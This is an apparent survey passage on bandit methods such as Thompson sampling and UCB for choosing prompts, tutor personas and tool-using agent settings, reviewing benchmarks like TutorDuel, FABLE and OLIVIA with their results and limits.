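Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. One change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for the shares of one-star to five-star ratings. Another is to let the arms fill a general shape with flat faces instead of a ball. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

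A controller that chooses among a few prompts avoids this difficulty. Because it has finitely many arms, it can use Exp3, an established randomised algorithm that makes no assumptions about how rewards arise. With $K$ prompts and $T$ rounds, the regret of Exp3 is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The new algorithm would be more relevant to an agent with continuous settings, such as tone and length.

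Kosoy and Pathak are motivated by AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that advanced AI pursues goals that people share, which they see as largely a learning problem. An AI that acts for its users has to learn about people and other AI systems, some of which may be as complex as itself, so it cannot expect any of its hypotheses to describe them completely. They give the example of two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a list of possibilities. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list, and then at least one player faces an opponent that none of its hypotheses describes. A robust hypothesis can be true while describing only part of the opponent's behaviour. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step towards the efficient learners that such situations require.

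## Experiments that choose prompts and answers for simulated users

Experimenters who want to measure regret on real text can use a language model to simulate the users. The model can judge every possible answer in advance, and the experimenters can then test every learning method on the same users and questions.

### TutorDuel

Puech and colleagues built TutorDuel, a benchmark in which a learning algorithm has to find the right teaching style for one student after another. Each student asks 24 questions and never returns. For every question, the algorithm shows answers from two of six tutor personas and finds out only which answer the student prefers. It starts with no preference data, but what it learns from one student can help with the next.

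The questions ask for a definition, a calculation or the reason why something is true. Each includes a remark about the student's situation, such as "I need a line I can quote in an exam." The language model GPT-6 Luna plays the students from short written profiles. For every question and pair of personas, it makes 16 choices, with the order and labels of the two answers varied, and a formula turns these choices into a probability. During a run, each choice is a random draw with that probability. Even when all 16 choices favour the same answer, the formula gives that answer only a 90 percent chance, so the simulated students regularly choose against their usual taste.

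The main results come from three groups of 350 students, none of whom were used to design the methods. One group follows eight hand-written profiles, including an engineer with a deadline and an adult returning to study. In the Composite group, every student has a different combination of seven traits, such as preferred length and tone. Each student in the Quirky group also has two quirks, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

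Regret in TutorDuel adds up the shortfalls of both answers, including the part that no learner can avoid because the two personas must differ. Let $R$ be a learner's total regret, $R_{\text{rand}}$ the expected regret of showing random pairs, and $G$ the unavoidable part. The score is the share of the avoidable regret of random pairs that the learner removes:

$$\text{score}=100\cdot\frac{R_{\text{rand}}-R}{R_{\text{rand}}-G}.$$

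With the hand-written profiles, random pairs have an avoidable regret of 2,317, and CODuel, the method Puech and colleagues propose, has 1,198, which gives it a score of 48. A score of 100 would mean showing the student's two favourite answers to every question, which no learner could be expected to do. The last two rows of the table give more realistic targets, which Puech and colleagues calculated with full knowledge of each student's preferences.

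| Method | Hand-written | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two personas for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Meta-Thompson sampling | 23 | 34 | 35 |
| Hierarchical Thompson sampling | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Greedy, starting afresh with each student | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Best weights for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

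The best of the other learning methods scored 33, 38 and 38, so CODuel is clearly ahead. It still achieves only a little over half of what a learner would if it knew each student's weights from the first question.

### Why Thompson sampling did poorly

Both Thompson sampling methods in the table assume that students' weights are normally distributed around a population average, which they estimate from completed sessions. Meta-Thompson sampling draws one plausible average at the start of each session and uses it as the centre of its prior for that student. Hierarchical Thompson sampling makes a new draw for every question, taking the student's own choices into account. Both then show the two personas that score highest in a single draw.

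Puech and colleagues tuned these methods on a separate group of students. The tuned version of hierarchical Thompson sampling assumes so little variation between students that 24 choices barely move a student's estimate away from the population average, so it treats nearly everyone alike. This works tolerably in the Composite and Quirky groups. Students with the hand-written profiles differ more from one another, and for them the method did worse than a greedy learner that uses no data from earlier students. Its low score is thus mainly due to its reliance on the average and has little to do with the random draws. Even when Puech and colleagues allowed for more variation between students, the method did worse than that greedy learner on the hand-written profiles at every setting they tried.

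A cleaner test of the random draws changes nothing else in CODuel, which sorts earlier students into types and estimates how likely a new student is to belong to each. One variant draws a type at random according to these probabilities and shows the personas that this type likes best. On the students used for development, this raised avoidable regret by 22 percent, and a UCB rule raised it by 13 percent. Drawing a type still led to about 25 percent more regret than greedy choice when Puech and colleagues supplied the true preferences of every type, so the learner's uncertainty about the types did not cause the increase.

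As in the earlier example of two prompts, acting on a random draw picks the wrong type more often than always acting on the more likely type. Greedy choice in CODuel can do better than either, because it averages over the types and may show one persona that each type likes, which limits the loss. The greedy learner also has to show two different answers, and the student's choice between them helps to identify the type, so the learner does much of its exploration without extra loss.

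Two features of the benchmark make deliberate exploration look worse than it might elsewhere. There are only 24 questions, which leaves few chances to make up for a poor answer with better ones later. Regret also counts both answers in full, whereas weak regret would count only the better one.

### What makes CODuel work

CODuel combines several parts.

1. After each session, it fits a model of the population to all completed sessions. The model is a mixture of up to 16 normal distributions, one for each type of student, plus a very broad one for students unlike any so far.
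2. A new student starts with this mixture as the prior. After each choice, CODuel updates its estimates within each type and gives more weight to the types that predicted the choice well.
3. To pick a pair of personas, it adds the expected regret of showing them now to the expected regret over the rest of the session, averaged over the two choices the student could make. It shows the pair with the lowest total.
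4. It uses the population model only if that model has predicted completed students' choices better than a learner that looks at each student alone. Otherwise it lets that simpler learner choose.
5. From the twentieth session on, it regularly corrects the rating model's scores for how well each persona suits a question, using the choices students have made.

Puech and colleagues then changed one part at a time. The table shows how much avoidable regret rose or fell as a result. All changes of more than 1 percent are statistically significant.

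| Change to CODuel | Hand-written | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the population | +30.9% | +28.9% | +30.7% |
| One narrow type for all students | +30.0% | +9.4% | +11.8% |
| One broad distribution instead of a mixture | +7.0% | −2.2% | −2.4% |
| Greedy pairs instead of looking ahead | +3.9% | −1.4% | −0.1% |
| No correction of the rating model's scores | +2.8% | +2.3% | +4.1% |
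| Population model always in use | +0.3% | −1.5% | −0.6% |

Knowledge of the population affects CODuel's performance far more than anything else. CODuel needs information about how much students vary as well as what they like on average, so it does badly when it models them as a single narrow type. It makes little difference whether it models the variation with one broad distribution or with many types.

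Looking ahead is the only part that explores on purpose, and it brought no significant gain over greedy pairs on the development students. It helped in one of the three main groups, hurt slightly in another and made no difference in the third, so a developer could leave it out and lose very little.

The population model helps more as it learns from more students. In the first quarter of each run, CODuel's avoidable regret per student was 14 to 16 percent lower than that of a greedy learner that starts afresh with each student. In the last quarter, it was 27 to 31 percent lower. The gains are uneven, with scores among the hand-written profiles ranging from 29 for a student retaking the course to 61 for a graduate student in history.

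Using evidence from earlier users can also do harm. Puech and colleagues ran a second set of simulations, in which numerical formulas generated the preferences and the learner's assumptions held exactly. When users came in two similar types, hierarchical Thompson sampling had about a third of the regret of a greedy learner that started afresh with each user. When users had nothing in common, it had nearly twice the greedy learner's regret, because it kept pulling its estimates for each new user towards a meaningless average. CODuel matched the greedy learner in that case, but its regret was 13 percent higher without the check in step 4. The check made little difference in the three tutoring groups, but a company would still be wise to include it if it does not yet know how much its users have in common.

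### How far the simulated students resemble people

To check the simulated choices, two of the paper's authors each read 204 pairs of answers and picked the one they thought the described student would prefer. The model agreed with one of them in 74.0 percent of cases and with the other in 73.0 percent. The two agreed with each other in 69.6 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Their agreement with the model rose to 85 percent when its 16 choices were unanimous.

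This check is small and lenient. Neither author was a student of the kind described, and one had written the profiles. The check shows that the model interprets a profile about as well as another careful reader would, but real students might not choose as their profiles suggest.

Puech and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, TypeSafe Jev, playing the students. CODuel again came first, with scores of 59, 55 and 53. The ranking of the weaker methods depended more on which model played the students. In the Quirky group, hierarchical Thompson sampling beat the greedy learner that starts afresh by 38 to 28 when GPT-6 Luna played the students, but lost to it by 29 to 40 when Jev did. It is therefore unclear which of these two methods would do better with real students.

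The simulated students are also steadier than people. Their tastes stay the same for all 24 questions, whatever the tutor does, and they never get bored, skip a comparison or leave early. Some of this consistency comes from averaging GPT-6 Luna's choices across four ways of presenting each pair into one fixed probability. The choices themselves depended a good deal on which answer came first, and all four presentations led to the same answer only about 54 percent of the time.

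The simulated students in TutorDuel have fixed tastes, which favours greedy learning because a good early estimate stays accurate. If real students' tastes shift during a course, exploration could be more useful than it is here. The benchmark is therefore most useful for ruling methods out, since a method that fails to learn the tastes of patient students who never change is unlikely to do better with real ones. Puech and colleagues didn't measure real students' satisfaction or learning, so a high score doesn't show that either would improve.

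### Choosing answers for training feedback

Exploration did far better in an earlier experiment, published by Dwaracherla and colleagues in 2024. They used double Thompson sampling to decide which pairs of answers raters should compare, so that a reward model could quickly learn what people like. They measured only how good the final choices were, so poor answers shown to raters along the way did not count against exploration.

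The raters were simulated by a reward model built on Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data collected by Anthropic. The learner's own reward model used the much smaller Gemini Nano, so that the raters' preferences would be more complex than the learner could represent. The learner received the raters' choices in batches of 32. To test the learned reward model, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each of 2,048 new requests. The learned reward model picked one answer per request, and the simulator compared it with an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano.

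Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 choices to reach a level of quality that took 30,000 with random pairs of answers. The best method that didn't estimate uncertainty, which favoured answers with high predicted rewards, performed much worse than double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair of answers where the simulator preferred one 57.5 percent of the time. Both methods at some point favoured the less preferred answer. Double Thompson sampling corrected this because its estimates remained uncertain and it kept testing, while the other method was still wrong after 40,000 choices.

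The ensemble of ten networks was much better than one network at predicting two choices jointly, though no better at predicting single choices. Joint prediction requires estimating which errors tend to occur together. Exploration depends on this estimate because a comparison is useful to the extent that its result changes predictions about other answers.

These results apply to a crowd, not a single user. When the simulator judged the same pair of answers twice, it gave the same verdict only about 62 percent of the time, as expected if it preferred one answer roughly three times in four. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this as disagreement between raters. The learner was therefore learning which answers please people on average, and it had tens of thousands of choices to do so, while a tutor has 24 for each student.

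Later work extended the method to training the language model itself. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) combined Thompson sampling with a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, in a system that learns fully online. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the results that the usual approach, which collects all its choices before training, achieved with 200,000.

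However, they no longer used double Thompson sampling. For each request, the model wrote 16 answers, and the learner selected the pair whose outcome its 100 networks disagreed about most. In one example, the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have provided almost no information, so the learner chose "positive" and "Neutral." instead.

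A very similar rule lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. The 2026 rule likely succeeded in part because the language model kept improving, so it wrote fewer poor answers for the rule to waste comparisons on.

The tenfold saving comes partly from exploration and partly from updating the model while choices come in. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving with a million choices, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond their data. Their raters were also simulated, by a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In both experiments the simulator chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumed, so neither shows what happens when people choose in some other way.

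### A language model as the reward predictor

*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the reward of each arm, instead of a formula such as a weighted sum of features. Its method, TS-LLM, repeats four steps.

1. Put the features and rewards of all earlier choices into the language model's prompt.
2. Have the model predict the reward of each available arm, one at a time.
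3. Choose the arm with the highest prediction and observe its reward.
4. Over time, lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

The randomness of the output loosely substitutes for a draw from the posterior. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the draws for an arm narrow as evidence about that arm comes in, whereas in TS-LLM they narrow because the developer has scheduled a lower temperature. Nothing ensures that TS-LLM's predictions vary most for the arms with the least evidence. Every fixed temperature that Sun and colleagues tried gave worse results than lowering the temperature on a schedule.

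The tests of TS-LLM mainly used GPT-3.5-Turbo, on problems with 16 arms, four features per arm and rewards from four kinds of formula. TS-LLM had lower regret than a language model that picked arms directly. When rewards were a weighted sum of the features, it did about as well as linear UCB, which needs no language model and takes a fraction of a second. TS-LLM's potential advantage is in problems where nobody knows what formula to assume.

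Two tests with text are closer to the problem of choosing prompts. In one, the arms were names of concepts, and the task was to find the concept that fitted a passage. TS-LLM and direct choice did about equally well, because the model could read the names. In the other, the arms were product tags in the form of meaningless numbers. TS-LLM did much better than direct choice, and its lead grew when the number of arms rose from 10 to 30. System prompts are meaningful text, so a company choosing between them would probably see a result closer to the first. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at choosing directly.

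A version for pairwise choices predicts how often each arm would beat 15 others, selects the arm with the highest average, and pairs it with the arm most likely to beat it. With 16 arms, a single comparison requires 256 predictions. Sun and colleagues compared this version only with random choice and measured regret only for the first arm.

### Searching for a prompt with a model as judge

A company can also use a simulated judge to improve its prompts before any customer sees them. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this with Wu and Liu's double Thompson sampling. It starts with 20 or 50 prompts written by a language model. In each round, the algorithm picks two prompts, a model answers the same set of questions with each, and a judge model decides which answers are better. After rounds 10 and 20, the optimizer replaces the ten weakest prompts with ten variations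 on the three best, so it can find prompts that were not in the original set.

The main test used 16 sets of reasoning questions, with Llama 3.3 as both the writer and the judge. The optimizer never saw the correct answers. Among methods that do not need correct answers, its prompts had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 sets. On a task about tracking seven objects, for example, its prompts reached 64.1 percent accuracy, compared with 54.3 percent for the next best method.

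It is unclear how much of this is due to Thompson sampling, because the optimizer used 750 judgments per run, while its closest rival, which keeps whichever of two prompts wins and discards the other, used about 60. Writing new prompts during the run also helped, and did so significantly on half of the 16 sets. On one of them, it raised accuracy from 91.9 to 97.9 percent.

A separate test on search-engine questions isolates the effect of the rule for picking pairs by giving every rule the same number of judgments. After 15 rounds, the prompts found by double Thompson sampling scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher than those found by comparing random pairs, on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored 0.06 to 0.08 points higher than those found by a UCB rule, which did worse than random pairs on one task. Thompson sampling therefore made better use of the limited judgments, but the differences were small.

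The quality of the judge mattered more. When two prompts gave different answers to a question about geometric shapes, Llama 3.3 picked the correct one only 59 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The algorithm found the best of 20 prompts within four rounds when the judge always favoured the more accurate prompt, but with Llama 3.3 as the judge, its chosen prompt still ranked between sixth and eighth at the end. Replacing Llama 3.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of correct judgments to 87 percent and led to better prompts.

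Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer may favour a style that suits its particular judge. They had four other models score the answers to the search-engine questions, and all four also scored the optimizer's prompts higher than the closest rival's, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Ten graduate students then compared 20 pairs of answers to which Llama 3.3 had given different scores, and on average 87 percent of them agreed with the model about which answer was better. The students used the same criteria as the judge, such as accuracy and completeness. Most people can usually recognise the better answer by such criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that a model could predict matters of taste, such as whether a customer prefers a warm tone or a brisk one.

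## Experiments that steer tool-using agents

When an agent uses tools, a controller has more to decide than the wording of a prompt, and it often gets less feedback on each decision. For example, a user who asks an agent to change a flight may give a single rating after the agent has looked up the booking, checked the airline's rules and asked a question. A thumbs down could be about the question, the wait or the length of the answer.

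Results have varied widely across experiments with tool-using agents, and the exploration rule explains little of the variation. More of it depends on how many options the learner has, whether evidence about one option is also used to estimate others, what prior information the learner starts with, and how many tasks it gets.

### How FABLE learns from one rating

Jin and colleagues call their controller FABLE. It keeps a separate posterior for each user. In its main test it made three choices before each task:

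- the agent's memory could cover the current message or the whole conversation;
- the agent could gather information in the standard way, verify what it found, or ask the user for anything missing;
- the answer could be direct, concise, or guided, with more explanation.

These choices make 18 combined settings. FABLE adds the chosen one to the agent's prompt as a fixed set of instructions.

The learner uses linear Thompson sampling, with one feature for each option and one for each pair of options. Each setting contains three options and three pairs, so it has six active features. The following example assumes that all weights start with the same variance, and it leaves out the features that describe the request. A rating that raises the estimate for one setting by 0.6 also adds 0.3 to the estimates for the five settings that differ from it in one option, and 0.1 to the estimates for the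 eight that share only one option with it. One rating is therefore evidence about 13 of the other 17 settings.

The weights describe only how a user's taste differs from a default. The developer gives each setting a fixed score in advance, for instance a bonus for asking a question when a request is ambiguous, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. After each task, FABLE subtracts this score from the feedback and learns from the remainder.

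FABLE uses the user's onboarding responses to shape the prior. It treats a stated preference for concise over detailed answers as an imaginary rating, whose precision sets how much it counts. Suppose the weights for concise and detailed answers have an $N(0,I)$ prior, and the imaginary rating puts concise answers 1 point above detailed ones, with variance 1. The estimates become 1/3 for concise and −1/3 for detailed. If the user then rates a concise answer −1 and a detailed one +1, with the same variance, both estimates return to zero. An imaginary rating with ten times the precision would take ten such pairs of real ratings to cancel.

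### Why a penalty cannot replace the filter

As mentioned earlier, a filter removes forbidden settings before FABLE makes any random draw. The software around FABLE applies this filter before each task.

If a developer instead leaves the forbidden settings in and subtracts a large penalty from their scores, an optimistic draw could still select one, as Jin and colleagues point out. Suppose feedback runs from −1 to 1, the penalty is 3, and a forbidden setting otherwise looks as good as the best permitted one. If the difference between their draws has a standard deviation of 1, the forbidden setting is selected in 0.13 percent of tasks and has a 74 percent chance of being selected at least once in 1,000 tasks. The regret bound for FABLE requires a widened posterior, which made the standard deviation about seven times as large in the earlier example with two habits. With that much spread, the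 forbidden setting would be selected about a third of the time.

After enough ratings of runs that use the forbidden setting, the estimated preference would also cancel most or all of the penalty. If the agent uses the setting and the user gives the worst possible rating, −1, FABLE subtracts the fixed score of −3 and is left with +2, which counts as evidence that this user likes the setting more than expected. A rating of +1 from a pleased user would leave +4.

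The filter's quality depends on its rules, which FABLE neither learns nor checks. The filter also limits what FABLE can learn from ratings. If a user always blocks stored memories, FABLE can't find out which kind of memory that user would have liked.

### What the prior did and what learning added

The main test used tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer, a telecom company and a bank. The agent uses tools that change the simulated records, and the benchmark checks whether the agent solved the task. The language model Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the customer. Jin and colleagues gave each customer a preference for either concise answers that begin with the outcome or answers with more explanation.

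Each of 12 runs had 20 learning tasks, followed by 20 evaluation tasks during which the learner no longer updated. The two tastes shared the tasks of a run, so FABLE had only about ten tasks in which to learn each one. Apart from limits at the ends of the scale, the personalised reward was

$$0.75\,R+0.25\,A-0.1\,c,$$

where $R$ is the benchmark's own reward for the task, $A$ a fixed formula's score for how well the answer's length fitted the customer's taste (the alignment score), and $c$ the cost of the setting.

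Some versions also left out promotion, a step in which FABLE writes a preference into the agent's stored notes once it is confident enough.

| Version | Personalised reward | Alignment | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a controller | 0.563 | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| Full FABLE | 0.640 | 0.717 | 62.5% |
| Onboarding but no learning | 0.635 | 0.693 | 62.5% |
| Learning but no promotion | 0.614 | 0.686 | 60.0% |
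| Separate weight for each setting | 0.631 | 0.695 | 62.1% |
| Learning but no onboarding | 0.569 | 0.553 | 58.3% |

FABLE raised the personalised reward by 0.077 and alignment by 0.281 compared with the unaided agent, and both gains are statistically significant. Alignment has a weight of 0.25 in the reward, so it accounts for about 0.070 of the 0.077 gain. FABLE therefore mostly improved the length of the answers. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.7 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −4.6 to 7.9. FABLE solved fewer airline tasks than the unaided agent (73 percent versus 85 percent) but more telecom tasks (62 percent versus 48 percent).

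Most of the alignment came from onboarding. Removing it lowered alignment by 0.163, while removing all online learning lowered it by only 0.024. Even that small gain may not have come from updating the posterior, since the version that updated but never promoted a preference scored slightly lower than the version with no online learning.

The tau2-bench test left little to learn from ratings, because the onboarding information was the customer's assigned taste and so was correct. Real users may describe their tastes inaccurately, which would leave more to learn from their ratings. If the onboarding answers are reliable, a developer could simply put them in the prompt, but the test did not include that alternative.

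A smaller test on mathematics problems, with a single synthetic user, compared FABLE with putting the user's full profile in the prompt. The full profile gave an alignment score of 0.795, compared with 0.711 for FABLE and 0.779 for FABLE without learning. Learning lowered alignment because the feedback also subtracted up to 0.5 for settings that demanded more of the answer. The reported scores imply that the version without learning always lost the full 0.5, while the version with learning lost about 0.32 on average. Its reward rose from 0.235 to 0.366, so it did learn what the feedback rewarded, even though this matched what the user wanted less closely.

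### Too many options for too few tasks

Paul (2026), in *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe for Making Frozen LLM*, gave online learners far more configurations to choose from. The learners set an agent's prompt style, tool use, memory, planning, checking and maximum number of steps, with three options for each, which makes $3^6=729$ configurations. Neither of the two learners used Thompson sampling. One was epsilon-greedy, with a separate linear estimate for each configuration. The other used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes a configuration more likely when its reward exceeds the recent average.

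The baseline was a static prompt with one fixed configuration and worked examples. An optimiser had selected the examples in advance by testing them on a small set of tasks with known solutions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when each learner had 25 to 60 tasks per run.

| Task and language model | Static prompt | Random choice | Epsilon-greedy | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
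| Customer records, Haiku | 96 | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| Customer records, Sonnet | 91 | 58 | 60 | 48 |
| Customer records, Qwen 7B | 56 | 56 | 64 | 68 |
| Coding, Haiku | 88 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Coding, Sonnet | 100 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Coding, Qwen 7B | 88 | 68 | 72 | 76 |
| Answering from documents, Haiku | 39 | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| Answering from documents, Sonnet | 53 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| Answering from documents, Qwen 7B | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

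The static prompt matched or beat the online learners in seven of the nine cases, not in all of them as Paul concludes. It lost to both learners on coding with Haiku and on customer records with Qwen, where each method had a single run of 25 tasks. In most cases, the learners did about as well as random choice, which is more worrying than their losses to the static prompt.

To test whether the learners only needed more tasks, Paul gave them 300 per run on the customer records with Haiku. They solved 61 to 65 percent, still far below the static prompt's 96 percent. The epsilon-greedy learner's success rate stayed almost flat, while REINFORCE's rose from 60 percent in the first 50 tasks to 74 percent in the last 50.

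Paul attributes this to sample size, citing a theoretical result that such a policy needs a number of samples on the order of the number of actions. With 300 tasks, a learner cannot try even half of the 729 configurations once. The epsilon-greedy learner also started with every estimate above the highest reward ever observed, so that it would try every configuration. This fixed a problem in an early version, which started all estimates at zero and broke ties in favour of the first configuration on the list. That configuration had no tools, so the learner solved none of its first five tasks. With 729 configurations, the fix probably kept the learner trying new ones until the end of the run.

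The missing tools also explain why the learners got stuck where they did. A third of all configurations switch tools off, and these cannot solve a task that requires changing records, so random choice can succeed at most 67 percent of the time. A learner only had to discover that tools should stay on, but if it estimates each configuration separately, the failure of one without tools doesn't change its estimates for the other 242. A model with one weight for each option would probably find the pattern within 15 or 20 tasks. A filter like FABLE's would remove all 243 configurations without tools before the first task.

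Thompson sampling with separate counts would have had much the same trouble. Suppose it has tried 150 configurations once each, and 100 of them succeeded. With flat priors, it still picks an untried configuration next about 74 percent of the time, because the highest of the 579 draws for untried configurations is almost always very close to 1. If untried configurations succeed 64 percent of the time and previously successful ones 96 percent, its next choice succeeds about 72 percent of the time.

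Jin and colleagues have some evidence that sharing evidence between combinations helps when there are many options. In another test, FABLE chose among 180 combinations for simulated users with 30 tasks each. Without onboarding, it solved 8.2 percent of online shopping tasks, compared with 1.0 percent for a learner that did not share evidence. In a test on moving objects, the figures were 5.2 and 2.3 percent. But choosing by fixed default scores, with no learning, solved 7.7 and 5.5 percent, so sharing mainly kept learning from making the results worse. With onboarding, FABLE reached 13.3 and 7.8 percent.

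Paul recommends launching with an optimised static prompt and adding online learning later. Paul leaves to future work the natural next step of starting the learner's estimates from that prompt's configuration. The static prompt had the advantage of being optimised on tasks with known solutions, which a company may lack. Such tasks can show which settings get the work done, but not which tone a particular customer prefers.

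### Thompson sampling against UCB

*Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* reports more favourable results across hundreds of tasks. Its controller chooses among four options for the agent: working without memory, looking at similar past cases, using general guidance drawn from earlier cases, or writing new guidance first. It estimates the value of each option from nine features that summarise how relevant and successful the retrieved memories are. Automatic tests or a judge model provide feedback after every task.

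The experiment compared Thompson sampling with a linear UCB rule on four benchmarks and four language models. Thompson sampling solved more tasks on the first attempt in 8 of the 16 benchmark-model combinations, UCB did so in 7, and the two tied in one.

| Rule for using memory | Average first-attempt success |
|---|---|
| Never use memory | 45.0% |
| Always use past cases | 54.2% |
| Hand-written rule | 54.4% |
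| Always use or write guidance | 54.5% |
| UCB | 54.8% |
| Thompson sampling | 55.6% |

Adding memory raised the success rate by more than nine percentage points, regardless of how the agent decided when to use it. Using Thompson sampling to learn when to use memory added about one more point. This additional gain was larger for some models. With GPT-5.2, the better of the two learned controllers beat the better fixed rule on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

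Thompson sampling's lead over UCB is mostly due to three combinations, where it was ahead by 3.3, 4.8 and 6.5 points. Each result comes from a single run, and an early choice changes which memories the agent has later, so a second run could turn out differently. The UCB bonus was 3 times the model's uncertainty, while Thompson sampling's draws had a standard deviation of only half the model's uncertainty. The UCB controller therefore explored much more, and a smaller bonus might have closed or reversed the gap. Both settings came from a trial on 100 coding tasks.

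Continuing to update the controller seemed to help. When the experimenters stopped updating it halfway through, while the memory kept growing, first-attempt success with GPT-5.2 fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. These results again come from single runs, but they fit the idea that a controller has to keep adapting as the memory changes.

Since the two rules perform similarly, a developer can choose between them on practical grounds. In *OLIVIA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) preferred UCB partly because the noise in Thompson sampling "can be harder to diagnose in deployment". If an agent calls the wrong tool, an engineer can reproduce a UCB decision from the stored evidence alone, but needs the random draw as well to reproduce a Thompson sampling decision. A company can record that draw with each decision.

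### Feedback at every step

OLIVIA picks each tool call within a task, which is a finer choice than the other controllers make. Just before the agent names its next tool, OLIVIA reads the language model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the task and the reasoning so far. It scores each tool by taking a weighted sum of the hidden state, with separate weights for each tool, and adding the UCB bonus. The weights start from the model's internal representation of the tool's name, so the controller can choose sensibly before any feedback arrives. OLIVIA works only with models that expose their hidden states, which most commercial services do not.

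Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA on four tool-use benchmarks with two small language models. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards choosing the right tools and penalises missing or unnecessary ones. Compared with the same agent without learning, OLIVIA with Qwen3-4B raised F1 from 0.520 to 0.585 on one benchmark and from 0.272 to 0.366 on another. The gains on the other two were 0.031 and 0.016. A plain bandit scored the same with both models and did worse than the agent without learning on every benchmark.

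OLIVIA learned from much richer feedback than most products get. It received feedback after every tool call on whether that tool was on the list of correct ones, so a task with four calls provided four ratings. In a simulation, a learner with feedback at each step chose the best action 98 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when feedback came only at the end of the task. A controller that relies on one thumbs up or down per task has the same disadvantage as the learner with end-of-task feedback, however good its rule for exploring.

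### Learning from thumbs up and down

In *Optimizing Life Sciences Agents in Real-Time using Reinforcement Learning*, Chadderwala (2025) used Thompson sampling with such ratings to steer an agent that answers questions about drugs, genes and clinical care. The controller chose whether the agent should answer directly or reason step by step, which of five tool options it should use, or which of five specialist prompts it should follow. Making all three choices at once would have meant 50 combinations, so Chadderwala treated each choice as a separate problem with 30 questions.

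| Decision | Options | Thumbs up with Thompson sampling | Thumbs up with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or step-by-step | 2 | 23 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Tool | 5 | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Specialist prompt | 5 | 22 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The differences are large, but with so few questions, only the difference for tools is statistically significant on its own by Fisher's exact test. Chadderwala does not report who gave the ratings or how many people took part. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since a few keyword rules could send questions about drug interactions to a drug database.

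In Chadderwala's comparison, Thompson sampling needed an average of 18.3 questions to reach a 70 percent success rate, compared with 21.5 for UCB and 24.7 for epsilon-greedy. The standard deviations were between 4 and 6 questions. With that much variation, it would take about 18 runs of each method to establish that Thompson sampling is faster than UCB, but Chadderwala does not give the number of runs.

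The algorithm also differs from ordinary Beta counts in how it records feedback. It describes each question by five features between 0 and 1, such as its length and the share of drug-related keywords it contains. A thumbs up adds these values to the stored counts, and the algorithm multiplies the counts by the next question's features. If a question has a single nonzero feature of 0.2, a thumbs up therefore adds only 0.04 to the success count when the same question returns. There is no good statistical reason for the algorithm to learn this slowly from short, simple questions.

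FABLE also did well in a small test where it only had to decide whether to search the web. Ten questions needed current information, such as the latest version of a programming language, and ten had answers that do not change. FABLE chose correctly on 18 of the 20, including all of the last ten, while a version that didn't learn chose correctly on 14. The test was run once, with error-free feedback, and the difference could be due to chance.

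A rough calculation shows why short lists of options are so much easier. Suppose one option pleases 77 percent of users and every other option pleases 50 percent, about the rates in the life-sciences test. By the measure behind the Lai-Robbins bound, it takes about 17 ratings of a poor option to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is that poor. With two options, only one poor option needs those 17 ratings. If ratings of one option give no information about the others, 18 options require about 300 ratings of poor options, and 729 require more than 12,000. Few people will rate even 300 tasks. A controller that serves individual users therefore needs a very short list, or it has to get most of its knowledge from elsewhere, such as the onboarding answers in FABLE or the earlier students in TutorDuel.

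## Trials with real users

Tests at Yahoo did much to revive interest in Thompson sampling in 2011, although the method did not choose what any visitor saw. Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* compared it with UCB and greedy rules in simulations and on advertising and news data.

One simulation tested delayed feedback. The learner chose among ten items with random success rates, and a new item occasionally replaced an old one. The table shows total regret over a million choices.

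| Choices between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

Delay hurt UCB more than Thompson sampling, because UCB repeats the same choice until the next update. Both rules did far worse with 1,000 choices between updates, so Thompson sampling's random draws reduce the effect of delay but don't remove it.

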